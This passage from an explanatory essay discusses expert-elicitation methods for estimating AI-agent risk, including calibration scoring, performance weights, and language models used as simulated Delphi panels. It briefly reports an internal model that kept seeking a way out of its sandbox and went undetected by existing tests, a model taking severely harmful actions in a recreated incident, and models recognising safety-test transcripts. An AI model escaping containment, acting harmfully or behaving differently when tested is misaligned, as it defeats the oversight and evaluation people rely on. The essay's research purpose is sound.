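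Fatigue affects both the estimates and the scores. Fifteen calibration questions require each expert to give 45 quantiles, in addition to those for the target questions. Hanea and Nane suggest mixing calibration and target questions so that the experts aren't tired for only one kind. This partly conflicts with supervising the retrodictions, but a company could ask those on a short call and mix the predictions with the target questions afterwards. Murray and colleagues spread their questions over a longer period. They also left out questions about AI's effect on any step of a cyberattack that already had more than an 85% chance of success, because AI could add little to it. Cutting unimportant target questions is better than cutting calibration questions, because the calibration test is already short.

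### When scores expire

Experts who score well on questions about last year's agents may not score well on questions about next year's. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for long periods, that behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not detected. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they were supposed to work. The new one often kept looking for a way out, and OpenAI paused access to it. An expert who had judged from the older models how often agents try to get round a block would have given too low an estimate on question 7.

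Failure rates can also fall quickly. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Someone who knew the older model well might have been much too pessimistic about its successors.

An analyst can update the scores as new answers arrive and drop the oldest ones. But if four prediction questions are answered each quarter, it takes almost a year to collect 15, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. A shorter window makes the scores noisier, but a longer one measures how well experts understood systems that are no longer in use. As a compromise, the analyst can keep the older answers but check whether the same experts still do well on the newest questions. If they don't, the analyst should stop using the old weights.

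The panel should also agree in advance which changes would invalidate its estimates. The Montserrat scientists, similarly, met again after each significant event. For an agent, these changes could include a new model, permission to spend money, or the ability to work for days instead of minutes. Next year's audit will reveal the true rate of serious unauthorised actions, so the panel's target question can then join the next panel's calibration set.

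### When equal weights are safer

Equal weights will often be better than performance weights for a first AI panel. The analyst may have only ten questions about one or two agents, and these could provide only as much information as five or six independent questions. There is little reason to use performance weights if everyone on the panel scores badly, or if those weights do worse than equal weights on questions held back for testing. There is also little reason to use them when the target is a catastrophe and all the questions concern common failures, or when a new kind of agent has replaced the one in the questions.

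Performance weights are easier to justify for the rate of serious unauthorised actions. That target resembles the calibration questions, the answer will be known within a year, and a few experts may prove so overconfident that even a short test reveals it. The analyst could then reduce those experts' weights without using an optimised cut-off, which might give all the weight to one person.

Even if the experts' estimates are weighted equally, the calibration questions are still worth asking, provided the analyst publishes the scores. A table should list each expert's bin counts, calibration score and information score under a code number, along with the same figures for the equally weighted combination. It should also give the target estimates under equal and performance-based weights. If the two sets of estimates are similar, the choice of weights makes little difference. If they differ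 a lot, the decision-maker can see which experts account for the difference and ask them for their reasons.

The table can also show an error that the whole panel shares. If nearly all the true answers were above the panel's combined median, as they were for the joint reactor study's panel on dry surfaces, the company would have good reason to suspect that the panel's estimate for next year is too low.

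## Language models as scored experts

Calibration tests are short mainly because human experts get tired. The critics calculated that detecting a small difference in calibration takes 1,546 judgements, which a language model could give in an afternoon. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports spending about $530 on 3,715 calls to two commercial models. At that price, 1,546 judgements would cost about $220. The analyst can also start a fresh conversation for every question, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

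The limit is then the number of suitable questions, because someone still has to find hundreds of quantities that people have measured and the model has not seen. Adding more questions achieves little if their answers depend on the same underlying factor.

A very long test also distorts the Classical Model's weights. Suppose one model's 90% ranges miss the truth 20% of the time and another's miss it 18% of the time, with the misses split evenly between too high and too low. After 100 questions, the second model's calibration score would be almost four times the first's. After 1,000 questions, it would be about 2.5 million times the first's, although the two models are almost equally overconfident. The analyst can avoid this by using all 1,000 answers to measure the share of true values in each bin, but calculating the score as if there had been 20 questions, which reduces the ratio to about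 1.2.

### Weights from exam questions

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* tested a form of performance weighting on two public sets of exam questions: MMLU, with four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, with up to ten. One panel had three strong models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4. A second panel added DeepSeek-v3.2, GPT-OSS-20b and two versions of Qwen 3.5. Each model gave a probability for every option. The study used 20% of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the rest to test them, and averaged the results over five random splits.

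They call their method Cooke weighting, but it doesn't use the Classical Model's calibration and information scores. Each model instead gets a single score per subject, the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the N right answers:

S = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N  and  w ∝ e^S

The quantity e^S is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a model that typically puts 80% on the right answer gets twice the weight of one that typically puts 40% on it. Confident mistakes reduce a model's weight sharply. A model that puts 90% on the right answer for nine questions and 1% for the tenth has a geometric mean of only 57%.

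This is the kind of proper scoring rule that Cooke rejects as a basis for weights, because it rewards knowing the answer as well as being calibrated. Rewarding knowledge seems reasonable for exam questions. The formula also produces much more even weights than the Classical Model usually does. Applying it to the three strong models' overall MMLU-Pro scores gives weights of roughly 41%, 35% and 24%.

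The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. Global weights use the same formula but give each model one weight for all subjects. Accuracy weights depend only on how many of the subject's calibration questions a model got right.

| Method | MMLU, 3 models | MMLU-Pro, 3 models | MMLU, 7 models | MMLU-Pro, 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, as reported | 93.8 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
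| Majority vote | 94.2 | 87.0 | 92.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal weights | 93.9 | 86.0 | 92.1 | 83.8 |
| Accuracy weights | 94.1 | 86.5 | 92.7 | 85.3 |
| Global weights | 94.2 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 87.0 |
| Log-score weights by subject | 94.0 | 88.0 | 94.3 | 87.8 |

With three strong models, the choice of method hardly mattered on MMLU. When four mostly weaker models were added, the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than two percentage points with equal weights but by about a quarter of a point with log-score weights, as the theory of averaging predicts.

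On MMLU-Pro, Claude alone did as well as the weighted panel of seven, but the panel made fewer confident mistakes. It gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude. The panel had the same 1.8% rate with equal weights, so this benefit came from averaging, not from the performance weights.

### Adding unreliable models

The researchers then added artificial experts to the panel. Some gave random probabilities, some were confident in a wrong answer, and some always chose the same option. Majority voting and equal weights became much less accurate as the number of these experts grew. The log-score weights were the most robust. Global weights were nearly as robust, because experts that are bad at every subject are easy to identify from any set of questions.

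A harder test combined three real models with five artificial experts whose reliability depended on the subject. In one version, the artificial experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, accuracy was 67% with equal weights, 85% with global weights and 89% with subject-specific weights. In the other version, each artificial expert knew one subject and was unreliable elsewhere. On business questions, global weights did worse than equal weights, at 88% against 98%, because the business specialists had lost most of their weight through errors in other subjects. Accuracy on these questions was 100% with subject-specific weights.

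This supports the advice to choose calibration questions from the same field as the target questions, but narrower tests need more questions. With five calibration questions per subject, subject-specific weights gave the right answer 85.9% of the time on MMLU-Pro, compared with 86.5% for global weights. With 50 per subject, subject-specific weights did better, at 87.4% compared with 86.8%. Models have an advantage here because a human panel could hardly answer 50 questions on each of several subjects.

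The experiment differs greatly from risk estimation. Every question had a right answer among the listed options, and the test questions came from the same subjects and exams as the calibration questions. An analyst estimating the damage from AI agents has no list of options and no comparable set of questions about billion-dollar losses, with known answers, to use for calibration.

### A simulated Delphi panel

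Lorenz and Fritz, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, replace the members of a Delphi panel with language models. They give one model five personas: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona receives the evidence and gives an estimate with reasons. A separate model call summarises the answers without attributing them, and the personas then revise their estimates. The panel's result is the unweighted average. The method allows for performance weights, but Lorenz and Fritz did not test any.

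Nobody can observe the quantities such a panel is meant to estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz look for signs of unreliability instead. In their first test, they hid one AI agent's published success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the personas to estimate it from the other agents' results and a description of each agent. They repeated this for every result on three benchmarks, then again with the names and descriptions removed. These are the correlations between estimates and true rates in the February 2026 version of the paper:

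| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, full information | Claude Opus 4.1, full information | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.92 | 0.94 | about 0.82 |
| Cybench | 0.87 | 0.95 | near zero or negative |
| CyberGym | above 0.94 | above 0.94 | about 0.5 to 0.7 |

The BountyBench result is less impressive than it looks. Agents patch software flaws much more easily than they detect them, so predicting the average for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79.

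A high correlation doesn't show that estimates are calibrated, though Lorenz and Fritz call this a test of calibration. A panel that always gave half the true rate would have a correlation of 1. A later revision of the paper adds a better check, which groups the estimates by size and compares each group's average estimate with its average true rate. On BountyBench and Cybench, the gaps were no larger than chance would produce. On CyberGym, they averaged 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model, which is small but more than chance can explain. This check still covers only single estimates, whereas the Classical Model would test whether the personas' ranges contain the true value as often as they should.

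The benchmark test also seems to have left out the Delphi procedure. The revision lists 600 calls to each model for BountyBench, which has 30 results. With five personas and four levels of information, those results require 600 estimates, which leaves no calls for a summary or a second round. The test therefore shows that the models can predict benchmark scores, but not that discussion between personas improves the predictions.

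The second test, sensitivity to evidence, compares the table's last column with the others. The estimates improved as the models received more information, and on Cybench the agents' identities helped more than the description of the benchmark. A useful estimator should behave this way, but the improvement doesn't show that the estimates move by the right amount. In the revision, Lorenz and Fritz gave a simulated panel new measurements of melting ice sheets. The panel's median projections of sea-level rise fell by about 20%, and they decline to say whether a change of that size was justified.

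For the third test, they repeated an earlier study in which two human panels estimated how often criminals would succeed in developing malware with the help of increasingly capable AI. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from the first human panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points. The two human panels differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from the second panel's by at least 11.6 points. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from the first panel's by 12.8 points. The exercise with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

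### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI had already used simulated experts for the eight cyberattack scenarios that its human panel did not cover. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and asked each to break a benchmark task into steps, judge the difficulty and estimate how an AI that could do the task would change each risk factor. They used a single round because a second one made little difference. A human specialist then checked all the values for implausible ones, but this would not catch wrong values that looked reasonable.

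The simulated experts also assessed the human panel's scenario, ransomware against small businesses. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the simulated experts put the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack at half the human figures, their estimate of total risk would be one eighth as high. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

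The personas also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. The human experts' distributions had longer tails when the assumed AI was more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems. The personas' distributions showed no such pattern.

The language model's estimates of risk sometimes fell when the AI became more capable. The prompt said the AI could do the harder task and all the easier ones, so extra ability should not have made an attacker less dangerous. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack, or that their ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates.

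In two of the scenarios that no human panel checked, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the model put the risk with current AI below the risk without it. Part of the reason was the model's view that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another part was an effect of its narrow ranges. SaferAI's program calculates the mean of a quantity as

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

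Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 20 with a most likely value of 2, which gives a mean of 4.8. A persona thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 3 but gives a range of only 2 to 5. The mean falls to 3.2, although the persona expected an increase. An analyst who saw only the final figure would conclude that AI makes the attack less harmful.

Murray and colleagues call the agreement on the ransomware scenario tentatively promising and ask for more validation. They also argue that language models need only match human forecasters to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper. That is reasonable for filling in minor parts of a large model, but the simulated experts did not match the human ones on the quantities that decide the total.

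### Five personas are not five experts

Personas of one model share its training, so they probably share most of its errors. If the errors of any two personas have a correlation of 0.8, either five or fifty personas provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts.

Lorenz and Fritz tested how much the personas matter by replacing all five with the same generic superforecaster. This changed the estimates in the malware study by an average of 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Switching from one model to the other changed them by at least 7.8 points. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the results come mostly from the Delphi structure, not the personas' expertise. The findings fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that all five personas express the same model's judgment.

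An obvious reply is to use models from different developers, as the exam-question study did. The revision of *Scalable Delphi* shows both the promise and the limits of this, because it repeats SaferAI's ransomware study with two models. (Fritz is also a co-author of the SaferAI study, so the two projects are not fully independent.) These are the median estimates for the most capable AI:

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
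|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of the increase in attacks, which is about 4-fold for GPT-5.1, 6-fold for the human experts and almost 80-fold for Claude Opus 4.1. SaferAI's simulated experts, which used a different Claude model, gave lower estimates of quantities than the human experts did. Language models are therefore neither cautious nor alarmist as a group, and the choice of model can matter more than any other part of the procedure.

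Their written reasons don't show which is right. Both models mentioned the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different estimates. Lorenz and Fritz analyzed 1,862 written reasons from people and models and found that, after adjusting for the panel and the question, the type of reasoning explained only another 1.8% of the variation in the estimates. Because the disagreement is so large, scores on related questions with known answers would be valuable, but none of these studies collected such scores for numbers of attackers or attacks.

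Models from different developers can also make the same mistake. SaferAI wrote in its worksheet that 30% of ransomware victims pay, and that the average payment among them is $550,000. It then asked an ambiguous question about the average ransom. Four of the five personas in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The human experts started from $550,000, as SaferAI had intended. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

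Discussion made the error worse in one panel by spreading a misreading. The only Claude persona with the intended reading had estimated $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after the summary showed that it was an outlier. In the motor neurone disease study, by contrast, discussion had helped the human experts correct a misreading.

### Questions the model has already seen

A language model may have learned the answers to calibration questions in training, much as a human expert could look them up. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this on Cybench, the only one of their three benchmarks that came out before the models' training data ended. They asked each model to state the agents' success rates from memory, without seeing the agents' other results. The average errors were 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when the models had those results.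 For agents whose results came out after training, the errors with the same kind of evidence were only slightly larger, at 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memory evidently contributed little, if anything, to the models' accuracy.

The exam-question study has less protection against memorised answers, because MMLU and MMLU-Pro have been public for years. If a model had memorised some of them, the log-score rule would give it extra weight for skill it might not have on new questions. The Classical Model penalises ranges that contain too many answers, because a calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about one in ten. A model whose 90% ranges contained all of 100 known answers would get a calibration score of only about 0.0001. On a ten-question test, however, a model whose ranges contained every answer could get a calibration score of 0.55 and a very high information score.

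The safest calibration questions are about measurements made after a model's training ended, such as next month's audit of an AI agent. More such questions are available for an older model, but its training data contains less about current agents. Developers often replace their models, so the analyst has to repeat the test for each new one, though it is inexpensive to run.

### Agreement with people

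A language model's agreement with human experts is weak evidence that the model is accurate, partly because the experts may be wrong. Virologists and superforecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, so a simulated panel that matched their estimates would have been wrong too. Language models are also trained on much of what experts have written, and if a model is repeating their opinions, its agreement adds no new evidence.

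Disagreement is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nobody knows whether SaferAI's human experts overestimated the number of attackers or its simulated experts underestimated it. The comparison could still help find questions that need attention. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguous ransom question because of a gap between the panels' estimates. An analyst could also use a simulated panel to find and fix unclear wording before recruiting people.

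### AI systems as judges of AI risk

It is also somewhat circular to ask a language model how dangerous language models are. Its developer may have trained it to talk about its own abilities and risks in a particular way. It might play down those risks, or exaggerate them because its training data contains a great deal of alarming writing about AI. Prompting it to answer as a persona with a particular job title would not remove either tendency.

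There is only limited, indirect evidence on whether language models favour their own developers' systems. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 made similar and mostly accurate predictions of how AI agents would do on benchmarks, including agents built on models from their own developers. This suggests that neither model grossly favours its developer's systems when predicting capabilities. It is weak evidence about estimates of harm, where the same two models differed greatly on the number of attackers. Neither Lorenz and Fritz nor Murray and colleagues tested directly for such a bias.

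An analyst could test for it by comparing a model's errors on questions about its own developer's systems with its errors on questions about competitors' systems. The analyst could also ask the model the same risk question twice, once about an AI model and once about a team of human assistants with the same abilities, speed and cost. If the estimates differ, the label is affecting the answer.

Calibration questions would reveal a bias that affects every answer, but not one that affects only answers to the target questions. A developer's employee on a human panel poses the same problem. Models may be better at telling the two kinds of question apart, though, since OpenAI's researchers found that a model could recognise almost all transcripts of conventional safety tests. As with the employee, the analyst should mix predictions with the target questions and, for the most important estimates,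 also report the result without the language models.
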